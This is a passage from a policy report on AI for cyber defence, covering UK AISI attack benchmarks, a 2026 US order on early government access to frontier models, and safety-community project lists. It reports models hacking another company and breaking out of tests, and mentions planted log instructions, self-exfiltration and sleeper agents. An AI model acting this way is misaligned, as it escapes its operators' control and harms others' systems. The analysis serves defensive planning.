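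A buyer can reduce this burden by giving the general model one job and one fixed set of instructions, and by getting the supplier to agree not to change the version. Testing then takes about as much work as for a purpose-built system, though it may still be harder to find out when the model fails, because its inputs are free text instead of a few measurements.

Supporters of purpose-built tools also claim that these tools fail more predictably. This is true of simple ones. For example, an engineer can work out in advance that the tank check will raise a false alarm if a flow meter sticks. It's less true of a large neural network trained on network traffic, which is purpose-built but may be as hard to interpret as a language model. An organisation that wants predictable failure should therefore look for simple tools, and a fixed rule is simpler than any trained model.

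Small models can run on site, so they keep working when the internet connection fails or when staff cut it to shut out an intruder. Running them there also keeps engineering data inside the plant. Some general models can run on site too, because their developers publish them for anyone to run on their own machines. These usually lag behind the best commercial models and need expensive computers, but they may be good enough for a utility that wants help with documents.

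The remaining argument for purpose-built tools is the risk of misuse. A general model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, whereas an attacker who steals a model that predicts pump failures gains little. But some purpose-built tools would help attackers too, such as a fuzzer or a program that ranks the weak points of a power grid. Withholding general models from defenders would also achieve little if attackers already had them. The risk of misuse is a better reason to control who uses the strongest models than to keep a hospital from using one.

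### What UK AISI measured

The best public measurements of general models' cyber skill come from UK AISI and cover attack. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI gives models self-contained tasks in which they have to find and exploit weaknesses. Each task has an estimate of how long a human expert would need, based on timing real experts for more than a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. From the success rates, AISI calculates a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

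In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for progress since late 2024. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will have grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(t ÷ d)

In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one, so a 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 or 94 minutes. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

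Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures software engineering in a similar way, imply 4.2 months. But AISI's tests are close to the limit of what they can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

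AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first system to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The institute said that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

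| Model | "The Last Ones", 32 steps | "Cooling Tower", 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A true success rate from about 31% to 83% could plausibly produce 6 successes in 10, and a rate from about 11% to 60% could plausibly produce 3. Comparing the later version of Mythos Preview with its predecessor is more informative. The later version was the first to complete both cyber ranges, and AISI warned that such jumps can happen without a new release. An agency therefore takes a risk if it tests one version and assumes the next will behave the same.

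The networks were also small and undefended, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. A real utility might have alarms and staff who respond to them, or it might be as poorly protected as the test networks. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

These results are most relevant to finding flaws, where AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances with recent models. The tests give almost no evidence about detection, since a model may exploit every flaw in the suite and still raise too many false alarms when it reads 10 million harmless events.

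Success rates also mean different things to attackers and defenders. If an attacker can succeed in "Cooling Tower" 30% of the time and can try five times without anyone reacting, the chance of at least one success is 83%. A program that ran a real cooling tower correctly 30% of the time would be useless. The results support using general models to look for weaknesses in industrial systems, where a missed flaw leaves the owner no worse off, but not to control the equipment.

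### Comparisons on defensive tasks

Direct comparisons of general and specialised models on the same defensive work are scarce. CISA's pilot compared products with AI against products without it, and its public fact sheet has no detection rates. The pilot found that AI worked best alongside existing tools, which favours combining them, though the products it tested are now old.

Later tests don't compare purpose-built tools with general models either. In the British government's 2026 pilot, many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at finding flaws, but these were all general models. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge scored whole systems, so its results don't separate the contribution of general models from that of conventional tools.

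A fairer trial would test a conventional analyser, a general model, and the two together on software with known flaws, and count false reports as well as discoveries. If the software has 100 flaws, for example, a tool that finds 60 with 20 false reports may be more useful than one that finds 80 with 2,000 false reports, because someone has to read them all. The trial should therefore compare tools at the same number of reports and include the cost of computing and staff time.

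It should also publish how many flaws both tools find. If the analyser finds 50 of the 100 flaws and the model finds 60, together they could find between 60 and 100, or about 80 if they miss flaws independently. A buyer who already owns an analyser cares most about the flaws that only the model finds, and a simple ranking of the two tools would omit that number.

For detection, testers could replay the same recorded traffic, including staged attacks, through a specialised detector and a general model. They should set both tools to raise the same number of false alarms and then count the attacks each detects. Some of the traffic has to come from a plant or company that neither tool has seen, since testing only on the network where the specialised detector was trained will overstate its performance. Public recordings could favour the general model instead, because its training data may have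 included them. The datasets that both presidents wanted to open to researchers would help here, as long as researchers keep some recordings private for the final test.

### Combining the two

Many organisations won't have to choose, because a general model can direct conventional tools. Software around the model, called a "scaffold", passes the model's requests to other programs and returns the results. The model decides what to examine next, and the conventional tools do the work that needs exact or repeatable answers.

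| Job | Language model's part | Conventional tool's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Choose suspicious code and write test inputs | Run the program and record crashes |
| Sorting alerts | Look up the context and summarise it | Score every event and limit automatic actions |
| Repairing software | Draft a change | Rerun the tests |
| Watching a plant | Explain an alarm in plain words | Compare sensor readings with physics |
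| Recovering from an attack | Suggest the order of repairs | Check each backup against a known good copy |

In a program that manages pumps, a static analyser might list 200 places where the program copies data without checking its length. The model reads the surrounding code and discards 185 of them because an earlier check appears to make the copying safe. It writes test files for the other 15, and a fuzzer runs thousands of variations on each. Four of the 15 places cause crashes. The model drafts patches, and the fuzzer runs the same files again to check whether the crashes have stopped. A person then has to review four proven flaws and their patches instead of 200 warnings.

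The weak point is the 185 warnings that the model discarded. Engineers can check a random sample of them, but if they examine 30 and find no real flaws, the full 185 could still plausibly contain around 16. If they have enough computing time, they can also run the fuzzer on all 200 places, so that the model's judgement affects only the order of the work.

Combining the two kinds of tool solves most of the cost problem for alerts. In the earlier example, a cheap detector flags about 10,000 of the 10 million events. If the general model reads only those, it costs about $50 a day instead of $5,000, even if it uses 5,000 tokens per event to look up the background, ten times as many as before. However, the model can't catch attacks that the detector misses. Organisations can also send it a small random sample of unflagged events, but if only ten events in ten million are malicious, the sample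 will almost never include one. Sending it everything from a few critical machines would be a better use of the money.

A hybrid also creates risks that neither part has alone. A model that can run commands may act on its own bad advice instead of only writing it, and instructions planted in a log file could lead it to switch off a security tool. The scaffold should therefore enforce the limits, for instance by giving the model read-only access to logs and refusing any command that isn't on an approved list. Telling the model to behave carefully is a much weaker protection, because the attacker can write instructions too.

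Better scaffolds help attackers too. AISI used a simple one in its tests and expects that models could do more with stronger ones. The attack frameworks that CISA named in November 2026 appear to follow a similar design.

In a power station or waterworks, the safest hybrid may be one that uses the general model only before the tool goes into service. An engineer could ask a model to write the tank check and difficult test cases, such as a stuck meter, a second pump or a leak. The engineer reviews a few dozen lines of code, runs the cases on spare equipment and installs the result. The plant then runs a short fixed program that works without an internet connection and always gives the same answer to the same readings. If the utility later fits a stronger pump, the engineer can ask a newer model to revise the check, then repeat the tests. The fixed program can't respond to surprises as a general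 model could, so staff may still want a general model in the office to help investigate alarms.

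## Giving defenders early access to frontier models

Software suppliers and water companies can use a frontier model to look for flaws only if its developer gives them access. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave selected organisations access, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as capable. Two months later President Trump gave the government a role in choosing who gets such models first.

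### From a secret test to trusted partners

Section 3 of the June 2026 order, in the text that the White House issued, creates a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult NIST, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, and may share results with developers and researchers.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
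3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The terms have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against insiders who might steal the model.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

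Trump's order caps the time the government has a model before trusted partners receive it at 30 days. The cap does not cover the time before public release. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 September, admits trusted partners on 1 October and opens the model to everyone on 1 December, the government has it to itself for 30 days, and a bank among the partners then has 61 days before criminals can use the public version. The order sets no minimum for the partners' period, so a developer could release a model to the public the day after its partners receive it and still comply.

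In section 2 of the order, Trump told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Section 3, which covers early access, mentions only critical infrastructure in general, and the order has no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Large companies could therefore take all the early places. A hospital couldn't sue over this, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

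The bar on mandatory licensing only stops officials from treating section 3 as authority for a licence or permit. Congress could still require one, and officials could still use other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore not regard the process as entirely optional.

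Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Trump added the secret threshold and the government's say over who else gets access.

### What Trump dropped from the drafts

Officials had considered something stricter. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recalls that some officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Officials had already removed mandatory tests from the draft described in Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests*.

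Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly lobbied against the order, while OpenAI is said to have supported it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the shelved text "about as mild an intervention" as a serious government response could be.

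The order the president signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the three lead agencies must consult.

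The shorter review gives officials less time for testing, but it may help defenders elsewhere. If the developer finishes the model on the same date either way, trusted partners can start looking for flaws up to 60 days sooner.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the final order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it was voluntary in name only and expected officials to use it to gain more control over AI. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had only delayed the order, because Trump then signed practically the same document. BGR still called the voluntary framework a workable starting point, which is a fair description of a first attempt.

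### What officials delivered after 60 days

The deadline for the test and the voluntary framework was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to invited companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials didn't plan to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

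Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account. A covered model must be closed-source, perform at the state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that are as close to public release as possible.

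This last request makes sense for testers, because a model's abilities can change late in development. But it could shorten defenders' early access. Once a model is nearly ready to sell, each extra day of exclusive access for trusted partners costs the developer a day of sales.

Trump's order doesn't use the words "closed-source", but the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects that making a model downloadable doesn't remove its risk. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

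Excluding open models has a practical justification, since officials can't recall a model that is already on thousands of computers, and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's Kimi K3 or Qwen. But this reasoning doesn't cover an open model that an American company has finished and not yet released, even though that is the only time a review could make a difference.

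Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials did not let the invited companies photograph the final document, so they were relying on memory. They still didn't know how to contact the government about a model, who would review it or exactly which models counted. Some had influenced the text. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft, and that the White House accepted their request to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) without interference.

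Keeping the test itself secret makes sense because attackers could use it to measure and improve their own tools. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies officials didn't brief may not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be joining. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wants the framework document published.

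Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would judge models, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on two gaps. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Nobody can tell whether an organisation is eligible to be a trusted partner. The federation proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while cleared officials keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for partners based on what they do.

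Publishing the criteria would take little effort and probably wouldn't help attackers, since a rule such as "maintains software that at least 1,000 hospitals use" contains nothing about how well a model can break into a computer. Publication would also make favouritism easier to spot. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told *The Register* that government involvement could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic had already had such a conflict. The Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued.

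### The developers' own schemes

Anthropic was choosing its own trusted partners before the government had a procedure for doing so. In April, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, Tom's Hardware reports, and Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it would expand the project from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq.

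According to Anthropic's public ledger, participants have so far found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. CISA, which is responsible for helping infrastructure operators, did not get Mythos in the first round, although some of the companies it advises did.

OpenAI first announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cyber version of an existing model. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen those safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its Astra announcement. OpenAI's published results on repairs come from Patch the Planet.

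Anthropic kept its whole model from most people, while OpenAI withholds some of its model's abilities from them. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, because a small company can use Astra for ordinary security work without joining anything. Its weakness is that defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. An engineer who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous needs a working attack, which the safeguard has to refuse to give anyone who hasn't been vetted. The vetting also has to be quick, because a defender who waits six weeks for approval loses much of the benefit.

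### How long the head start lasts

Supporters of early access argue that defenders who get a model first can fix the vulnerabilities it finds before attackers start looking for them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents Trump's order as a way to protect critical infrastructure. Whether early access works as supporters expect depends partly on how soon attackers get an equally capable model.

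Anthropic made Mythos available to selected organisations in April, and by 5 May its closest rival, OpenAI, had matched its capabilities with GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But OpenAI can monitor and block its users, so GPT-5.5 ended defenders' head start only against attackers who could get round its controls. An open-weight model of the same strength would end it against all attackers, because people who run their own copy can remove the safeguards.

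It is harder to establish how far open models trail in hacking. In May, Axios described Chinese developers as racing to catch up, and by August the industry was discussing Kimi K3 and Qwen as advanced open models that the framework could not cover. That suggests a lead of months rather than years, but it isn't a measurement. A model that trails by three months on general tests can trail by much more, or less, at breaking into networks.

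The choice of model mattered little in the British government's pilot, which is indirect evidence against the head-start argument. If the same holds elsewhere, defenders without early access can do useful work with ordinary models, but so can attackers with slightly older ones.

### Whether anyone can patch in time

The IBM and Red Hat report on open-source software cited a study in which half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days. If operators remove such flaws at a steady rate, the share gone after t days is

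share removed = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ 358)

| Length of head start | Share of flaws removed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% |
| 90 days | 16% |
| 180 days | 29% |
| 365 days | 51% |

The table is optimistic in one way, because it counts time only from when a fix exists and leaves out the time needed to check the model's findings and develop fixes. Fixing only some flaws may not protect an organisation, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a hospital has ten serious flaws and an independent 50% chance of fixing each before the head start ends, the chance that it fixes all ten is about 0.1%.

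But some flaws matter more than others. If only two of the hospital's ten flaws are reachable from the internet, staff can fix those in a few days and leave the rest. CISA's directive on patching is based on this principle. A short head start is useful if someone ranks the findings well, and much less useful if defenders treat every finding alike. Releasing a model to everyone at once would give defenders no head start.

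### Whether the model stays contained

Early access also fails if attackers get hold of the model during that period. Suppose each participating organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. The chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200, so giving more defenders access also increases the risk. The damage depends on where the model runs. If it stays on the developer's computers, an intruder with a stolen login can use it until somebody notices, but doesn't get a copy.

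Models, rather than careless partners, caused the worst incidents of 2026. OpenAI confirmed in July that its own models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had done the same three times, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The framework reportedly requires logs and limits on staff access, which protect a model from people but do less to stop a model that attacks a system by itself. Axios' September sources also said that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. A trusted partner might therefore connect a model to its network without knowing that the model had broken out of a test.

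Six companies promised the government stronger controls on 29 September, when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates fall months after the first partners received Mythos.

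### Whether small operators can use it

Biometric Update notes that the order leaves open whether small organisations can absorb, staff and securely operate such tools. Suppose a rural hospital's one computer specialist can spare four hours a week, and a frontier model reports 60 possible flaws that each take an hour to check. The checking alone would take 15 weeks, well over the 61 days in the earlier example. The hospital also couldn't write patches for most of its software, because it doesn't have the source code.

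Software suppliers are in a much better position than hospitals to check and act on the findings. If 500 hospitals use the same patient records program, its supplier can spend 60 hours checking the findings once, instead of each hospital doing the same, which would take 30,000 hours in total. The supplier can also fix the code. This is a strong reason to give early access to the makers of widely used software before hospitals, although Trump's list of small operators might suggest the opposite order. Each hospital would still have to install the update, and some old equipment no longer has a supplier to update it.

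Early access to models like Mythos doesn't help with the problem Minnesota's water systems appear to have had, which was factory-default passwords. A utility can change those without a frontier model, though it may have to send someone to the pumping station.

### Money and staff

Trump provided no new money for any of this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year, and it is unclear how the government will pay for more tools and services for states and local authorities. Trump asked budget officials to look for grants, but only for applicants "developing" advanced AI that detects flaws. A community bank that wants to buy such a tool doesn't fit that description.

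The order requires CISA to help design the classified test, advise the Treasury on the clearinghouse, direct the defence of civilian federal systems, and get tools to small operators. The agency is taking on this work after losing about a third of its staff. Trump also told the federal personnel office to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force. Those hires could ease the shortage in Washington, but the order provides none for town utilities.

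The government's civilian model testers are also short of resources. NIST's testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling the post temporarily. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

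## How the safety community's lists differ

Researchers and funders mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI have their own lists. These include more projects that protect AI models than the agencies' lists do, and fewer that a hospital or water company could use today. Both groups want to repair old software. In Britain, a public research funder now pays for work that began as a safety project.

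### Who wrote the lists and how they chose

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is the most general list. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote it for people who work on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They chose applications that would help with such a risk and could arrive sooner with extra effort. The list covers tools for understanding what is coming (such as AI forecasters), tools for coordination (such as automated checks on treaties), and tools aimed at particular risks.

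Only one entry, "AI tools for greatly improving information security", concerns cyber security. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons for it. Strong security could stop powerful models from spreading, which would make it easier for developers to agree not to race one another. It could also reduce the risk that a rogue model copies itself out of its developer's computers ("self-exfiltration"). They don't mention power stations, water or hospitals.

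Their second criterion partly explains the gap. They think extra effort might speed up an obviously profitable application by only a few weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Many companies already sell software that detects intruders, so by this reasoning intrusion detection is a poor choice for a philanthropist.

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It contains 16 proposals by guest authors, nine on science and seven on security, for American policymakers and philanthropists. The editors looked for things the country needs "which will not be built fast enough by default". The security proposals are:

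- **Operation Patchlight:** use advanced AI to give defenders an advantage in cyber security.
- **The Great Refactor:** rewrite important open-source code in a safer programming language.
- **A Sprint Toward Security Level 5:** protect American AI from attackers with the resources of a state.
- **Preventing AI Sleeper Agents:** have the Defense Department stage attacks and defences to find out whether American models are reliable.
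- **The Infinity Project:** use AI and mathematics to prove and improve results in science and security.
- **Hardware-based verification:** build checks into AI hardware that limit misuse without exposing private data.
- **Pathogen detection:** gather the genetic data that AI needs to spot new outbreaks.

IFP is only partly a safety organisation. Its editors accept much of the criticism that the AI safety community relies on "brittle, top-down control", such as licences for large models. They also think safety researchers have given too little thought to what defenders should do once dangerous capabilities are everywhere. IFP's introductory essay, *Preparing for Launch*, includes remembering the costs of stalled progress among its four principles. Even so, alejoacelas (2025), in *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, told readers of the Effective Altruism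 Forum that they might recognise some of IFP's authors, including Miles Brundage and Sella Nevo.

In 2026 IFP opened a rolling call for more proposals. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words that must explain why the market won't solve the problem soon enough. Those whose plans are published receive $10,000. The call's examples for cyber defence are a computing cluster that could keep running frontier models while under attack from the most capable adversaries, cheap tamper-proof hardware modules, robots with several layers of protection, and training tasks that teach AI to prove software correct. Under other headings IFP suggests an AI agent that watches an untrusted AI model for signs of compromise, and ways for a developer to prove what its computers are running without revealing the model.

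The call's advisers include Kathleen Fisher, who used to run an office at DARPA and is now chief executive of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair; and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Some of the same people influence several of these lists, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

The fourth list comes from the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a public funder of high-risk research. The programme funds tools that let AI systems produce software with mathematical proofs of its properties. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its director, Ammann, set out possible applications, from operating systems and cryptography to medical devices, electricity dispatch and "water and wastewater operations". Her list names more kinds of infrastructure than the other three.

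### The lists compared

| | American, British and Australian agencies | Forethought | IFP | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat feared | Criminals and hostile states, increasingly with AI | AI that escapes control; a race between developers | Attackers with cheap, capable AI; unreliable models | Attacks that use AI; software that nobody has checked |
| Asset protected | Government networks and critical infrastructure | Powerful AI models | Open-source code, AI models and computing clusters | Widely used software and hardware, later physical systems |
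| Kind of AI | Frontier models for finding flaws; narrow tools in plants | Applications built on general models | Mostly general models with tools around them | Frontier models that use a shared toolkit for proofs |
| Autonomy allowed | Narrow, reversible actions approved beforehand | No general limit | AI rewrites code and experts review it | Wide, where a program can check the result |
| How results are checked | Trials on the buyer's own systems, counts of activity | Benchmarks for each task | Automated tests and expert review | Machine-checked proofs and staged attacks |
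| Time horizon | From 30 days to about five years | Before the matching danger arrives | Three to five years for the Great Refactor | Eight-week sprints until the end of 2027 |
| Who pays | Public budgets for agencies; operators largely pay for their own tools | No budget | Government, philanthropists and companies | British taxpayers: £59 million |

In some cases, the people most worried about advanced AI would let it do more without supervision than the agencies would, because they chose work that a program can check. When an AI agent writes a proof, a small, simple program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the agent. No program can prove that a login at 3 a.m. came from an intruder, so officials want a person to decide whether to disconnect a hospital's server.

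### Testing the expected differences

The documents only partly match the expectation that officials list known attackers and current networks, while safety authors add stolen models, misbehaving AI, software proven correct, and work timed to finish before a new danger arrives.

The expectation that officials focus on past attacks fits CISA's guidance best. Its advice on water systems and its alert on attackers' use of AI both responded to such attacks. The expectation fits less well with the NCSC's forecasts, which looked two years ahead, and President Trump's June 2026 order, which deals with unreleased models.

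**Stolen models.** An AI model consists largely of the numbers that training produces, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt included information security for this reason, and IFP devoted a whole proposal to it. Neither CISA's 2023 roadmap nor its 2026 strategy has an objective specifically about weights. But in his national security memorandum of June 2026, Trump promised AI companies help with staff vetting and data-centre security, which made the idea official policy too. Trump wanted to protect American technology from rivals, while Forethought also hoped that fewer copies would make it easier to slow down.

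In 2024, President Biden's NSM-25 had already asked for laboratory tests of autonomous malicious behaviour by AI, whereas IFP proposed a defensive tool, an AI agent that watches another agent. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests brought the lists closer. By October, British ministers were preparing for "serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

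**Formally verified software** is on the safety community's lists but not on those of the civilian agencies. It is missing from CISA's 24 objectives and, as far as press accounts show, from its 2026 strategy. The strongest precedent for it comes from military research. DARPA's HACMS programme, which Fisher led, put formally verified components into real systems, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained staged attacks.

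Forethought makes the most distinctive argument about timing, which is that a modest effort to speed up a defence can matter a great deal if the defence is then ready before the attack. For example, if AI will be able to break into a certain type of controller in 12 months and a defence will take 14, speeding up the defence by three months would make it ready one month before the attack instead of two months after.

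The argument applies less well to finding software flaws, because attackers and defenders can use the same model unless someone controls who gets it first, as the June order tries to do. It applies better to jobs that attackers don't need done, such as rewriting vulnerable code or getting operators ready to install updates. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also recommend preparing datasets and tests early, so that a tool is ready as soon as models are good enough.

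None of the safety community's lists has a main item on sorting alerts, the task for which CISA lists the most tools, and none singles out rural hospitals or small utilities as Trump's order does. The government and safety lists match most closely in biology, where NSM-25's and Forethought's biosecurity lists both include screening to stop people from making dangerous pathogens.

### Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages

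Much of the world's basic software is written in C, a language from the 1970s that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. If a C program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name but doesn't check the length of the input, an attacker can send 200 bytes. The extra 136 overwrite whatever is stored next, and a skilled attacker can use them to take control of the program. Ordinary code in Rust, a newer language, can't do this. The compiler rejects many memory errors before the program runs, and an attempt to write past the end of the space stops the program.

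By a common estimate, memory errors account for about 70% of serious flaws in C and C++ code. Rewriting the code in a memory-safe language removes them all at once, including undiscovered ones. CISA and the White House's cyber office had for months urged developers to adopt such languages before DARPA stepped in, according to *DARPA Turns to AI to Help Turn C and C++ Code*. The obstacle was labour, since rewriting a moderately large program could take an expert several years.

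#### DARPA's TRACTOR

DARPA announced its Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) programme in July 2024, partly because the Defense Department has long-lived systems that depend heavily on C (DARPA, 2024). According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the programme combines language models with older ways of analysing programs, and aims for automatic translations as good as a skilled Rust developer's. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. The programme's manager, Dan Wallach, said that chatbots' translations were "often very good, but not always" (ITPro, *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*).

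DARPA pays several teams to try different methods. One, led by four universities, has $5 million to combine language models with formal methods, so that translations come with evidence of their accuracy, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Another includes the company Galois, whose *CRISP & CLEAR* explains that neither existing approach is enough alone, because mechanical translators produce Rust that is still unsafe and hard to read, while AI makes unpredictable mistakes and can take in only a limited amount of code.

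#### The Great Refactor

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Bradley and Sastry, proposes rewriting existing code in Rust rather than researching how to do it. A temporary non-profit would convert 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030, starting with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and a history of dangerous flaws, such as those that read files or handle network connections. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, and industry might provide 30 to 40% of that.

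The organisation would build software to check each translation by comparing the new library's behaviour with the old one's. These checks would go beyond ordinary tests and fuzzing, and experts would review the results. Staff would also help maintainers switch and persuade Linux distributors to adopt the new versions. The organisation would measure success by adoption as well as by lines translated. This is a better measure than CISA's 2023 count of AI uses, because a translated library doesn't improve security until it is installed.

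Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of about $2 billion. They assume that 0.5% of flaws are exploited at an average cost of $4.8 million, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. Each memory error then costs

expected cost = 0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the rewriting would have to remove about 74,000 memory errors. If 70% of flaws are memory errors, that implies about one flaw of any kind in every 1,000 lines. If attackers exploit only 0.05% of flaws, the cost per error falls to $5,400 and the savings to $400 million, still four times the budget. The estimate seems to leave out errors that the translation introduces, and it assumes that users install the new code.

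Bradley has since received grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding the non-profit, but the federal programme he and Sastry asked for would need tens of millions of dollars.

#### What the first results show

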